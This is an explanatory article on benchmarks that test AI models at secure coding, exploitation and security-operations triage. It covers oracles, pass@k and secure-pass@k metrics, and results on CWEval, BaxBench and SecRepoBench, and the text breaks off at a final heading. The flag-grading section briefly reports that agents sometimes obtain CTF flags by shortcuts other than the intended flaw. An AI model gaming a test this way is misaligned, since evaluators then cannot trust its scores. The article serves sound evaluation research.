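# Benchmarks for AI in cybersecurity: secure code, exploitation and defensive operations

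## What security work a benchmark can test, and how

A cybersecurity benchmark for AI is a fixed set of security tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Researchers give the tasks to several large language models (the text-generating systems behind ChatGPT and Claude) and compare their scores. People use the scores to judge whether a model is good enough to help defend a company, and whether it is good enough to help someone attack one. In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST published *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice that describes automated benchmarks as a common measurement instrument. They suit evaluators who are short of time, expertise or resources, but they cannot meet every evaluation objective.

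Benchmarks test three kinds of security work: writing and repairing secure code, finding and exploiting flaws, and defending running systems. A login page can illustrate all three.

### Three jobs around one login page

A developer writing a login page has to make it accept users who type the right password and reject everyone else, even when a visitor types something no honest user would. Many pages handle ordinary logins correctly but can still let an attacker in. The developer may have left a password in the source code, where administrators cannot change it. Or the page may insert whatever the visitor types directly into a database command, which lets the visitor alter the command.

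Both mistakes are common enough to have numbers in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which *New to CWE*, from the US non-profit company MITRE, describes as a community-developed list of types of weakness in software and hardware. Hard-coded credentials are CWE-798, and SQL injection, the database mistake, is CWE-89. A separate catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), has one record for each publicly disclosed vulnerability, according to the CVE Program's *About CVE*. SQL injection in general has a CWE number, while an SQL injection flaw in one shop's software gets a CVE number once it is public. *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)*, a glossary entry from the open-source security foundation OpenSSF, makes the same distinction. Benchmark authors use CWE to choose a range of flaw types to cover and CVE to find real cases to rebuild.

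A tester then attacks the page with the owner's permission. The tester has to find a flaw and build an exploit, which is an input or a program that uses the flaw to do something forbidden, such as logging in as the administrator. The difficulty depends heavily on what the tester knows at the start. In a zero-day setting, nobody has published the flaw and the tester has only the software. In a one-day setting, a description or a repair is already public, but many owners haven't installed the repair. Testers practise on capture-the-flag (CTF) puzzles, which they solve by recovering a secret string, the flag, that the organisers have hidden inside deliberately vulnerable software.

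The third job begins once the page is in daily use. An account signs in from Leeds at nine o'clock and from Singapore at ten, which triggers an alert for an analyst. Somebody may have stolen the password, or the employee may have switched on a company VPN, a private connection that makes traffic appear to come from elsewhere. False alarms like this are routine. An administrator described repeated alerts about privileged users whose sign-ins came from an Amsterdam address that belonged to Microsoft (xjt910, *Atypical Travel / Unfamiliar sign-in properties*, Microsoft forum).

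The analyst works in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's systems, investigates suspicious activity and responds to attacks. MITRE's *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022) observes that most organisations generate more data than a SOC can process. This data, called telemetry, consists of logs and other records that computers and networks produce of their own activity, such as who signed in, which program started and which machines contacted each other. The team makes it searchable by gathering it in a security information and event management (SIEM) platform, which the Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) defines as software that collects, centralises and analyses log data for security. Analysts query the platform much like a database.

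Alert triage means deciding whether an alert deserves attention. In *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers*, Habibzadeh, Feizi and Ebrahimi Atani (2025) describe junior analysts doing the triage, more experienced colleagues investigating the alerts they escalate, and the most experienced doing threat hunting, which means searching the telemetry for an intruder without an alert to prompt the search. Much of the information needed to settle the Singapore case is not in the logs. Microsoft's *How To* guide on investigating risky sign-ins suggests keeping a database of travelling staff and registering the company's VPN addresses, so that analysts can check an unexpected location against both.

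### The parts of a benchmark

Testing any of these jobs requires five things: a task, an environment, a harness, an oracle and a metric. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the example of a login page that lets visitors in when the password field is empty. The model must fix the flaw.

The *task* is that instruction plus the starting material and the conditions for success. The *environment* is whatever the model works on. For the repair, it is a copy of the code. For a tester, it is a live web application with its database, usually inside a container, a sealed compartment that keeps the attack away from real machines. For an analyst, it is a store of telemetry with an intrusion somewhere in it. Environments take a lot of work to build. Yan reports in *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* that each of the 40 real web application flaws in CVE-Bench took a person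 between 5 and 24 hours to reproduce and package.

The *harness* is the software that gives the model tools, runs it on the task, limits its budget and records the result. Many current benchmarks test a model as an agent, which repeatedly picks a tool, reads the output and decides what to do next. The harness makes this loop possible, so, as Anthropic points out, a test of an agent always tests the harness and the model together. Even small harness settings can affect the result. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026), a study of agents on 240 CTF challenges, capped spending at three dollars per attempt and counted any attempt that exceeded the cap as a failure. Under such a rule, a failed attempt may mean that the model was stuck, or that it was on the right track but reached the spending limit.

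The *oracle* is the check that determines whether an answer counts as correct, and the *metric* combines those verdicts into a number. Most of the disagreement over what a security benchmark measures is about the oracle.

### What each kind of oracle can detect

The simplest way to grade a benchmark is with a multiple-choice answer key. A question might ask which of four CWE entries covers a hard-coded password. Answers are easy to mark, and two markers never disagree, though a blind guess is right a quarter of the time. A right answer is evidence of knowledge, but not strong evidence that the model could find a hard-coded password in a real program. *SecRespond* (2026), a benchmark on responding to intrusions, also distinguishes earlier tests of knowledge from tests of operational ability.

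A static analyser examines source code without running it and looks for patterns often associated with flaws. It can assess code fragments that can't be run, and it can identify the suspicious line and the CWE type. But it also flags harmless code and misses flaws that don't match a pattern, such as a missing check that only managers can open a certain page. It doesn't test whether the code works, so an empty file would get a clean report.

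Executable tests run the code and check how it behaves. They replaced an older method that compared a model's program with a reference solution, which is unreliable because many differently written programs do the same job. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, found that incorrect programs often resembled the reference more closely than correct ones did. In Anthropic's login example, two tests must pass, one checking that the page rejects an empty password and the other that it rejects a missing one.

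A patch that blocked every user, including legitimate ones, would pass both of those tests, which is the method's persistent weakness. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) notes that scores from such tests depend heavily on the tests' quality, and that functional tests do not check whether code is vulnerable. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) finds that patching benchmarks include few tests of benign use, which would catch such a patch.

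Executable checks can also test attacks. CyberGym, a benchmark built on flaws in open-source programs, uses sanitizers, checks that developers compile into a program to make it crash as soon as it accesses memory it should not. The model submits an input, which counts only if it crashes the unrepaired version of the program and runs cleanly on the repaired one. This confirms that the input triggers the intended flaw and not some other bug.

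To grade a flag, a benchmark compares the submitted string with the correct one. A long random flag is too hard to guess, and the check works for any method of attack, including ones the task's author didn't think of. CVE-Bench also accepts any method, but instead of checking a string, its grader monitors the target for one of eight outcomes, such as an unauthorised administrator login.

However, an agent that finds and triggers the flaw but fails at the last step scores zero, the same as one that never finds it. Some benchmarks therefore award partial credit. Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level CTF tasks, breaks a challenge into intermediate questions, such as which file contains the flaw. A flag also doesn't show how the agent obtained it. Agents are supposed to reach it only through the vulnerability, but they sometimes find a shortcut. For ExploitGym, a benchmark of several hundred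 real flaws, two models read the agents' transcripts to confirm that each success had used the intended flaw, and Yan reports that the two agreed 94% of the time over 313 tasks. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* also uses two judge models, from different companies to limit the bias of either.

The closest defensive equivalent of a flag is an answer key for an investigation. The benchmark's author stages or records an intrusion, then writes questions with known answers, such as which account the intruder took over first and from what address. A correct answer is good evidence that the model could trace the intrusion through the logs. But the model learns from the question that there was an intrusion and roughly what to look for, and working those out is much of an analyst's job. Exact matching can also reject a correct answer in an unexpected format, and the key cannot be used to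 score a finding that the author overlooked.

Some outputs, such as an incident report or a plan for cleaning up an infected server, can be good in many ways and can't be reduced to a short answer. Benchmark authors often have another model mark these outputs against a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should contain. In *SecRespond*, an agent investigates a snapshot of a compromised machine's disk, and a judge model marks its analysis against a set of checkpoints. A judge model can credit a sound conclusion in unfamiliar wording, but it may give a different verdict if it marks the same answer again. Anthropic advises calibrating judge models against human experts, whose marking is the most trustworthy but also the slowest and most expensive.

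### From verdicts to scores

Language models give different answers to the same question on different runs, so a single attempt is a noisy measurement. The usual metric for code is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers passes the tests. The obvious way to measure it is to draw k answers and see whether any passes, but that estimate jumps about a good deal. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number of samples n (200 in their experiments), count the number c that pass, and calculate

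pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways of choosing b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible draws of k answers that contain only failures. Subtracting it from 1 leaves the share with at least one success.

Suppose a model writes the login page 10 times and 3 versions pass. For k = 1, the formula gives 1 − 7/10 = 0.30, which is the success rate. For k = 3, there are C(10, 3) = 120 ways to draw 3 versions, and C(7, 3) = 35 of them contain no working version, so pass@3 is 1 − 35/120, or about 0.71. Chen and colleagues show that the simpler estimate, 1 − 0.7³ or about 0.66, is biased. The benchmark's score is the average over all its problems.

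Whether 0.30 or 0.71 is the fairer description depends on the job. Pass@3 assumes that something can pick out the working answer afterwards. An attacker can often do this, since a failed exploit fails visibly and the attacker can try again, but a developer who accepts the first suggestion does not make that selection. For code that must be safe as well as working, a stricter variant called secure-pass@k also requires an answer to pass security tests. Anthropic's guide also describes a measure of the probability that all k attempts succeed. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time succeeds in three out of three attempts only about 42% of the time, which is a concern for anyone who needs it to work every night.

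Triage needs different metrics because most sign-ins are harmless. Suppose 10 of 1,000 sign-ins are by intruders, and a model flags 40 as suspicious, 8 of them correctly. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are real, here 8 out of 40, or 0.20. *Recall* is the share of real cases that the model flagged, here 8 out of 10, or 0.80. Authors often combine the two into an F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum, or 0.32 in this example. Accuracy would be useless here, since a model that never flagged anything would be right 99% of the time. Low recall means missed intruders, while low precision leads to what the Australian Signals Directorate calls alert fatigue, in which a team swamped by false alarms starts to miss the real ones or reach them late.

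A benchmark can also easily fail to measure precision. If every case is an attack, a model that labels everything an intrusion gets perfect precision and recall. A fair test needs many examples of routine activity that someone has verified as legitimate.

Existing benchmarks do not measure secure coding, exploitation and defence equally well, partly because some results are easier to check than others. A grader can test whether an exploit works and can at least run code, but the right verdict on a suspicious login from Singapore may depend on a travel booking that no log contains. It remains unclear how much an employer can infer about a model's judgement of such alerts from a good score at writing or attacking a login page.

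## Testing whether generated code is both correct and secure

Early tests of AI-written code checked only for security flaws. Pearce and colleagues had GitHub Copilot, one of the first coding assistants, write 1,689 programs and found vulnerabilities in 40% of them, according to *TOSSS* (Damie, Makhanu and colleagues, 2026). Other researchers then built benchmarks so that anyone could run the same kind of test on a new model.

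SecurityEval, which Siddiq and Santos released in 2022, has 130 short prompts based on CWE types. The model completes the code, and CodeQL, GitHub's static analyser, searches the result for flaws. The first CyberSecEval, which Bhatt and colleagues at Meta released in 2023, drew its prompts from real software. Its authors collected insecure code from open-source projects, then gave the model either the lines just before the flaw or an AI-written summary of the function. An analyser checked whether the model's version was insecure too. (The CyberSecEval family now also includes CyberSOCEval, a test of defensive analysis.)

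Damie and colleagues list the methods of 15 secure-coding benchmarks. Ten use a static analyser, and nine of those use no other check. In eleven of the 15, the model writes code from scratch, and two of these also test repair. In three others, including SecRepoBench, which works inside whole projects, the model completes existing code. The remaining one tests only repair. *SoK*, a survey of research on secure code generation (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2026), found that most benchmarks judge isolated functions, mainly in Python, and concentrate on a few types of flaw.

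### Flaws the analysers missed

A small change in how a program is written can hide a flaw from an analyser. *CWEVAL* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a CodeQL rule that SecurityEval uses to catch careless checks on web addresses. The rule caught two insecure programs, missed two others that differed only slightly, and flagged one that was safe. CyberSecEval's problem is more basic, because many of its samples are fragments with missing dependencies, which the analyser struggles to read. Peng and colleagues could reproduce the analyser's warnings for only 562 of the 1,916 samples labelled vulnerable.

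*A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025) shows how much the choice of analyser matters. It ran three analysers on the same Python programs, written by a security-trained version of the model Qwen2.5-Coder. CodeQL rated 99% of the programs secure, Bandit 75% and Bearer 65%. The researchers then inspected a little over 40 programs from another model by hand and found flaws in 21. CodeQL had caught 2 of the 21, Bandit 3 and Bearer 9. Language models used as judges made the opposite error and flagged safe programs. Qwen2.5-72B caught 20 of the flawed programs but also flagged 18 safe ones, and Llama 3.3 70B flagged every program. The sample is small, but CodeQL missed 19 of the 21 flawed programs, so its ratings can't support a claim that nearly all of a model's code is secure.

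Even a better analyser would pass code that does nothing. In one example from Dai and colleagues, DeepSeek-Coder had to write a function that creates files containing random numbers. Its first version worked, but it let a user reach folders they should not have been able to reach. With a security technique applied, the model produced only import lines and the function's name.

Researchers used to guard against this by measuring functionality on a separate benchmark. That doesn't help much, because ordinary coding benchmarks consist largely of algorithm puzzles that pose no security risk. A model can score well on both by solving the puzzles and leaving out security-sensitive code in the security tasks.

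### Tests and attacks on the same program

CWEval runs functional tests and security tests on the same program. Its 119 tasks cover 31 CWE types in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python. For each task, Peng and colleagues wrote a specification, both sets of tests and at least two reference programs.

The specification describes what a function should do and gives its exact inputs and outputs. It includes details that make security matter, such as a web address that comes from a user, but doesn't hint that the code should be secure. This imitates a request from a developer who knows little about security and wouldn't think to ask for it.

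The functional tests compare the program's output with the expected output. The security tests give the program hostile input and, depending on the flaw, check whether it finishes within a time limit, accesses memory it shouldn't, or leaves the data intact. For a login function, the functional tests would try right and wrong passwords. A security test would submit text meant to alter the database command, then check that the login fails and that nothing in the database has changed.

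Each task has reference programs that are used to check its tests. One is both working and secure, and must pass every test. Another works but contains the flaw, and must pass the functional tests and fail at least one security test.

BaxBench, also from 2025, applies the idea to complete web backends, the parts of web applications that run on the server, handle requests and store data. The model builds each of 28 scenarios in 14 frameworks (ready-made foundations for web applications), for a total of 392 tasks in six programming languages. Every version of a scenario has to offer the same interface, so the same tests can run against all 14.

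BaxBench tests the running application, first with functional tests that send ordinary requests and then with prepared attacks. A task counts as correct and secure if the application passes the functional tests and no attack succeeds. BaxBench covers only 13 CWE types, but as *MACGen* (2026) points out, a single scenario can involve several files and several possible vulnerabilities, whereas a CWEval task targets one vulnerability.

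Many generated applications can't be meaningfully attacked because they don't start or don't follow the specified interface. Patir and colleagues therefore don't report a security rate on its own for BaxBench, since applications too broken to attack would count as secure.

### One hundred login pages, three security rates

Suppose a model writes the login page from the previous section 100 times. Forty versions don't work, and attacks succeed against 30 of the 60 that do.

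If a model generates 100 login pages, 60 of which work and 30 of which both work and are secure, the measured security rate depends on which pages are counted. An analyser that finds no flaws in the 40 broken pages would rate 70% of all the pages secure. Among the working pages alone, the rate is 50%. But a developer who asks this model for a login page gets one that is both working and secure only 30% of the time.

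Secure-pass@k generalizes this last figure. It uses the pass@k formula but replaces the number of programs that pass the functional tests with *sp*, the number that pass both the functional and the security tests.

secure-pass@k = 1 − C(n−sp, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is 100 and sp is 30, so secure-pass@1 is 1 − 70/100, or 0.30. For k = 3 the formula gives about 0.66. Peng and colleagues call the same measure func-sec@k.

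The figure for three attempts is harder to justify here than for ordinary code. A developer can try three login pages and discard those that reject valid passwords, but the 30 insecure pages behave just like the secure ones in daily use. Without the benchmark's security tests, or someone able to write similar ones, the developer has no way to tell which of the three is secure.

The 50% figure is useful for estimating how much of the code that a developer would be tempted to accept is dangerous. It is misleading for comparing methods, because the share of working programs that are secure can rise when a method breaks some of them. If a security instruction cut the number of working pages from 60 to 25, and 20 of those were secure, the secure share would rise from 50% to 80% while the number of working, secure pages fell from 30 to 20.

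*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) tested whether a model writes safer code when a database supplies it with security requirements. In one run, the model built the 28 BaxBench scenarios in a single framework. Without the requirements, 26 applications worked and 17 of those (65%) were secure. With them, 21 worked and 18 of those (86%) were secure. The percentage rose mainly because fewer applications worked, and the number that were both working and secure increased by only one.

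### Security gains from deleted code

Dai and colleagues scored four techniques on correctness and security together. The inventors of each had reported clear security gains. SVEN and SafeCoder retrain a model on pairs of vulnerable and safe code. CodeGuard+ leaves the model unchanged and steers its choice of each token towards secure code. PromSec scans the output with an analyser and keeps rewriting the prompt until the analyser finds no problems.

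The researchers tested the techniques on five open models, and also tested PromSec on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. They used two sets of Python tasks, with 2,341 tasks in total. One set had no functional tests, so they had a language model generate inputs and ran the reference solutions on them to get the expected outputs. They counted a program as secure only if none of the three analysers flagged it.

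Most of the techniques lowered the joint score. PromSec more than halved it for both Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder on one of the task sets, and reduced it from 32% to 24% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The study's conference version, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2026), states that many of the techniques lowered the original model's performance by more than 50%. CodeGuard+ improved two of the models, but it had an advantage because the researchers chose its constraints based on the flaws that the analysers had found in the unmodified model's code.

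To find out why, Dai and colleagues read cases in which DeepSeek-Coder's code had gone from working but insecure to apparently secure but broken. PromSec had simply removed the vulnerable code in 92% of its 63 cases, and SVEN in 75% of its 69. A few outputs were nonsense, such as the word "task" repeated many times. In a quarter of SafeCoder's 20 cases, the program still had a flaw that all three analysers had missed.

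These are small models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, and the study still relies on static analysers that miss many vulnerabilities, according to its own results. The tests for one of its two task sets may also have been unreasonably strict. GPT-4o passed all the functional tests on only 9% of that set's tasks. Dai and colleagues attribute this to the tasks' difficulty, but tests that require details missing from the prompt would also lower the pass rate.

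The loss of functionality doesn't depend on the analysers, however, and CWEval's executable tests partly confirm it. Peng and colleagues found that SafeCoder lowered the share of CodeLlama-7B's programs that were both working and secure from 14% to 7%. Patir and colleagues found almost no change on the newer Qwen2.5-14B, from 41% to 40%. SafeCoder's inventors had measured security and functionality on separate benchmarks and reported much safer code with no loss of functionality. Neither joint test shows that benefit, and the harm SafeCoder does seems to vary with the model.

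### Scores since 2025

The first results on both benchmarks are now out of date. Of the 2024 models that Peng and colleagues tested on CWEval, GPT-4o did best, writing a working program 81% of the time and a working and secure one 50% of the time. When BaxBench appeared in early 2025, the best model, OpenAI's o1, produced working applications for 62% of the tasks. Across the models tested, attacks succeeded against roughly half of the working applications.

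Patir and colleagues give more recent results for both benchmarks, mainly for small models. The table shows their results for GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, a small OpenAI coding model, under four conditions. "Self-criticism" means the model reviews and revises its own code. "Codex agent" means the model works in OpenAI's Codex harness, where it can use files and a command line and run code.

| Benchmark | Condition | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working code |
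|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWEval | Plain prompt | 84.9% | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| CWEval | Security reminder | 82.4% | 72.3% | 87.8% |
| CWEval | Self-criticism | 59.7% | 57.1% | 95.8% |
| CWEval | Codex agent | 96.6% | 91.6% | 94.8% |
| BaxBench | Plain prompt | 52.6% | 34.2% | 65.0% |
| BaxBench | Security reminder | 53.8% | 38.3% | 71.1% |
| BaxBench | Self-criticism | 38.5% | 30.6% | 79.5% |
| BaxBench | Codex agent | 58.2% | 41.8% | 71.9% |

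With a plain prompt, two other small models scored about the same. GPT-5-Nano wrote working, secure code for 58.8% of CWEval tasks and 34.9% of BaxBench tasks, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so for 55.5% and 28.1%. Differences this small are weak evidence that one model is better than another, since each model had one attempt per task. The gap between GPT-5-Nano and GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini on CWEval is two tasks out of 119.

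Self-criticism followed the pattern that Dai and colleagues found. On CWEval it produced the highest share of working code that was secure in the table, but the lowest joint score of the four conditions. In one task the model replaced the specified encryption method with a more modern one. The change was sensible for security, but the program that had to decrypt the data could no longer read it.

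More encouragingly, the agent solved 109 of the 119 CWEval tasks without being shown the results of any attack. Patir and colleagues conclude that it was better at building programs, rather than more knowledgeable about security, and that security improved along with functionality. Since a small model left only ten tasks unsolved, CWEval has little room to distinguish between stronger ones.

BaxBench leaves more room for improvement, but some of its failures may not reflect coding ability. GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini scored zero on every Rust task under all four conditions. The agent also scored zero on every Ruby task, even though the same model with a plain prompt built working Ruby applications 32% of the time. Patir and colleagues count a missing evaluation as a failure, and such uniform zeros look more like a set-up problem than a lack of skill. Excluding Rust and Ruby would raise the agent's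 joint score from 42% to about 49%.

Whole applications are harder than single functions. In *SecPI* (2026), a study of security training for reasoning models, one configuration of the open model QwQ 32B scored 54% on CWEval and 18% on BaxBench. The study attributes the gap to training its models on self-contained problems rather than complete web services.

Models seem to be getting better at writing code that is both correct and secure. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) tested four successive versions each of GPT, Claude Sonnet and Llama on CWEval, with 100 programs per task. In all three families, the newest version wrote more such code than the oldest.

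### Vaguer instructions and simpler questions

A CWEval task specifies the function's name, inputs and outputs, but real requests are often vaguer. *DUALGAUGE* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses 307 plain-language task descriptions that contain no code, adapted from SecurityEval, CyberSecEval and CodeGuard+. Each task has its own functional and security tests, and the model may have to solve it in Python, C++ or JavaScript.

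Without a fixed interface, programs can differ in how they must be run and what form their answers take, so DualGauge uses an agent to get each one running without changing its logic. For the security tests, a language model, GPT-5 nano, then uses the code, the output and a record of which lines ran to judge whether the attack succeeded.

Output alone can hide a flaw. If one program refuses a request for a forbidden file and another tries to open the file but happens to fail, both may return nothing, and only the record of what ran distinguishes them.

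The researchers compared this judge with human labels on 307 verdicts. GPT-5 nano had a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.89, and two larger models did about as well. GPT-5 nano was least reliable on code and SQL injection, though there were only five or six cases of each.

The scores are much lower than on CWEval. With one attempt at each Python task, GPT-5 passed all the functional tests on 39% of tasks, all the security tests on 35%, and both on 15%. GPT-5.4 passed both on 24% of tasks in the Codex harness but only 10% in the OpenHands harness. Claude Opus 4.7 did worse in the Claude Code harness (5%) than when it answered directly (10%). Patir and colleagues found that over half of OpenHands' actions were suited to an existing project, such as listing directories, although the workspace was empty.

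When the researchers examined 15 functional failures from models that answered directly, 14 had the wrong form rather than the wrong computation. A model might wrap its result in extra structure, or write a command-line program where the tests expected a web service. A developer would notice that at once and fix it with one more instruction, so the figures above don't measure how often models write acceptable code.

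In nine out of ten cases where a program handled input badly, it did contain a check, but the check didn't cover the attack. GPT-5 passed 73% of the individual security tests in Python, but it passed every security test on only 35% of tasks.

CodeSecEval, from Wang, Luo and colleagues (2024), is closer to CWEval. It has 255 Python tasks across 77 CWE types and tests both writing and repairing code. In Damie and colleagues' comparison of 15 benchmarks, only CodeSecEval and CWEval assess security with purpose-written automated tests. CodeSecEval covers more than twice as many flaw types as CWEval, but three or four tasks per type are too few to show much about how well a model handles any one of them.

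In TOSSS, a benchmark by Damie and colleagues, the model chooses between two versions of the same function, from before and after a security repair, which avoids the problem of marking generated code. The pairs come from a collection of around 17,000 vulnerable functions with CVE records, so the benchmark can grow as people report and repair new flaws. The score is the share of pairs in which the model picks the repaired version, and random guessing would give 0.5.

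The study tested 14 models on 500 pairs in C or C++ and 500 in Java. When the prompt didn't mention security, scores on C and C++ ranged from 0.48 for Mistral Large to 0.88 for GLM-5, with GPT-5.4 at 0.87. Asking the models to pick the more secure version raised the average score by only two or three points, and it lowered the score of Codestral, a coding model.

Recognising secure code is much easier than writing it, though Damie and colleagues plausibly argue that a model that can't recognise it is unlikely to write it. On DualGauge's C++ tasks, GPT-5.4 in the Codex harness passed all the security tests only 46% of the time. These tasks differ from those Damie and colleagues used, so the comparison is loose. In the *SoK* survey, Patir and colleagues offer a closer comparison because they tested the same models on code generation and on thousands of questions about secure coding principles.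 All four systems in the main comparison averaged above 86% on the questions, but their rates of working, secure code were on average 48 percentage points lower on CWEval and 73 points lower on BaxBench.

A model could also score well on TOSSS without understanding the flaws, by choosing whichever version of the code looks more cautious, because security repairs often add a check. In the example that Damie and colleagues print, the only difference is one extra condition. The repairs are public too, so a model may have seen some of them in training.

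### Attacks that nobody ran

A successful attack proves that a program has a flaw, but no finite set of failed attacks can prove that it is secure. In CWEval and BaxBench, "secure" means that none of the benchmark's attacks succeeded against the program.

A login page that passes every test for SQL injection might still let an attacker guess passwords all day without locking the account. If nobody wrote a test for that, the page would count as secure. Adding a test can lower a page's chance of passing but never raise it, so the published rates are best read as upper limits on how much of the working code is secure, at least where the tests are sound.

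The attacks can also miss variations of a flaw they cover. Patir and colleagues describe a program that checked user input before sending it on, as good practice requires, but checked the wrong property. The benchmark's test happened to expose the mistake, but a less well-chosen test would have missed it, as would a reviewer who only confirmed that a check existed.

A model can also score higher if it knows what the tests will look for. BaxBench includes an optional security reminder written to match its tests. In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, this reminder raised the number of working, secure applications from 17 to 23 out of 28. The study treats the reminder as an unrealistic best case, since a developer wouldn't have a list of the coming attacks. However, a model trained on the published benchmark might have learned much the same list, which would raise its score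 without making its code any safer against other attacks.

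## Writing and repairing code in real repositories

Everything that determines whether a CWEval answer is secure fits on one page. Most software instead sits in a repository, which stores a project's source code and usually every past change to it, and code in one file can make a function in another safe or dangerous. For example, a function might put a user's name straight into a database command. This may do no harm for years because every page that calls the function rejects suspicious names first, until someone adds a page that doesn't. A model given only the function can't determine whether the function needs to check the name itself.

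*RealSec-bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects flaws from real Java projects. In some of them, the dangerous data passes through as many as 34 steps between functions, so the cause of a flaw can be far from its effect.

### Old repairs as new tasks

Most repository benchmarks start from a flaw that developers have already fixed. The fix shows where the flaw was, and the project usually has its own tests. The researchers delete the code around the fix, describe what the missing code should do without mentioning security, and ask a model to write it. They put the model's code into the project, run the project's tests, and then try the attack that worked before the fix.

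*SecRepoBench* (Shen, Dilgren and colleagues, 2026) has 318 tasks built this way from 27 C and C++ projects, covering 15 CWE types. The flaws come from ARVO, a collection of more than 5,000 flaws found by OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of semi-random inputs until one makes it crash. For each flaw, ARVO includes the input that caused the crash and the developers' repair.

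The researchers kept only repairs that changed a single function, then removed the smallest block of code that contained the repair. If the repair was only a security check, they also removed some ordinary code next to it, because removing the check alone would have hinted at what was missing. GPT-4o used the vulnerable and repaired versions to draft a description of the missing code, and the researchers edited out any hints about security. They also renamed one variable in each function, because models may have seen these projects in training. Models sometimes reproduced the developers' code word for word before the renaming, but the researchers found no such copies afterwards.

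An answer counts as correct if it passes the developers' tests, at least one of which must run the function in question. It counts as secure if the rebuilt project doesn't crash on the input that crashed the original.

The crash check usually gives a clear result, but it is narrow. Each task has only one crashing input, which a fuzzer found for the original code, and Shen and colleagues assume it also works as a test of new code. Flaws that never cause a crash, such as a login that accepts an expired password, can't appear in the benchmark.

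### What agents gain from the rest of the code

Shen and colleagues tested 29 models on their own and 15 agents, each combining a model with a harness. The models on their own received the function with the hole and five other functions that a search tool had picked as relevant, while the agents could explore the whole repository. The table shows some of the results, with one attempt per task.

| Set-up | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working code |
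|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 54.1% | 39.3% | 73% |
| GPT-5 in Aider | 69.5% | 50.6% | 73% |
| GPT-5 in OpenHands | 79.6% | 51.3% | 64% |
| OpenAI o3 alone | 47.5% | 32.4% | 68% |
| OpenAI o3 in OpenHands | 76.4% | 53.5% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | 52.2% | 31.1% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code | 74.5% | 50.3% | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 9.8% | 5.0% | 51% |

GPT-5 had the highest secure-pass@1 of any model without an agent, at 39.3%. It scored 53.8% on BaxBench, where models write an application from scratch.

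Agents raised the joint score by an average of 13.7 percentage points. Shen and colleagues attribute this mainly to agents writing more working code, since they can look things up in the repository and revise their work. The share of answers that passed the developers' tests rose by 18.3 points, and the share that passed the crash check rose by 14.5.

Even the 14.5 points probably overstate how much the agents improved security. Llama 3.1 8B passed the crash check on only 9.4% of tasks, which suggests that code that doesn't compile counts as insecure. If so, an agent can improve its security figure just by producing code that compiles. The last column of the table avoids this problem and shows no consistent gain. Working code from Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more often secure when the model ran inside an agent, but working code from GPT-5 was less often secure in OpenHands.

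The best combination, o3 in OpenHands, wrote code that failed to compile in 27 tasks, most often because it used names that didn't exist in the project. When its code worked but was insecure, the most common cause was a missing check, followed by an incorrect one. In one task, from the spelling checker Hunspell, the developers' repair checks that a position lies inside a word before reading the letter there. The model omitted that check both when it worked alone and when it worked as an agent, even though the agent could read the code that calculated the position.

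### Static rules, hidden code and hints

RealSec-bench has 105 tasks covering 19 CWE types. CodeQL found candidate flaws, a language model discarded false alarms and experts confirmed the rest. In tests of five models, retrieving related code from the repository helped the models write working programs but made almost no difference to security. General security instructions often led to code that didn't compile, and they didn't reliably prevent the flaws. The *RealSec-bench* paper says SecRepoBench lacks complex dependencies between files, but the agents' gains on SecRepoBench suggest that distant code matters even when the repair touches only one function.

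*A.S.E* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from Tencent and several universities, covers four common web flaws in five languages. It has 40 real cases and 80 variants of them, made by renaming things and rearranging the code so that a model couldn't rely on memory. A static rule written for each case marks the answers by tracing the path of the dangerous data and recognising the original flaw. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best of 26 models, with a score of 52.79. The score combines security with code quality and consistency between runs, so it isn't the percentage of answers that were secure.

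A rule written for one known flaw should make fewer mistakes than a general analyser. But A.S.E includes only cases where existing analysers had flagged the lines that the developers later changed, and RealSec-bench also starts from an analyser's findings. Neither benchmark therefore provides much evidence about the many flaws that analysers miss.

SecCodeBench-V2 uses no public code. In *SecCodeBench-V2 Technical Report*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 98 cases from vulnerabilities inside the Chinese company Alibaba, removed the sensitive details and built a small working project around each. The cases cover 22 CWE types in five languages. Each case has four versions, which ask the model to write a function or fix a vulnerable one, with or without a reminder about security. The answer must pass functional tests before any security test runs. If it fails them, the model receives the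 error messages and gets up to three more tries, so the scores aren't comparable with single-attempt results elsewhere.

Most of the security tests attack the running code. For flaws that are hard to trigger in a test, such as weak encryption or a password in the source code, an odd number of judge models vote on whether the flaw is present. A critical flaw counts four times as much as a medium one in the overall score. The models' scores are on a public website, not in the technical report.

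One of the printed examples includes a functional test that could reject a correct repair. The task is to repair a function that measures the delay to another computer, and the test fails any program that reports more than 10 milliseconds to an Alibaba server. A correct function would report a longer delay if the evaluation ran too far from that server.

### Newer agents, same flaws

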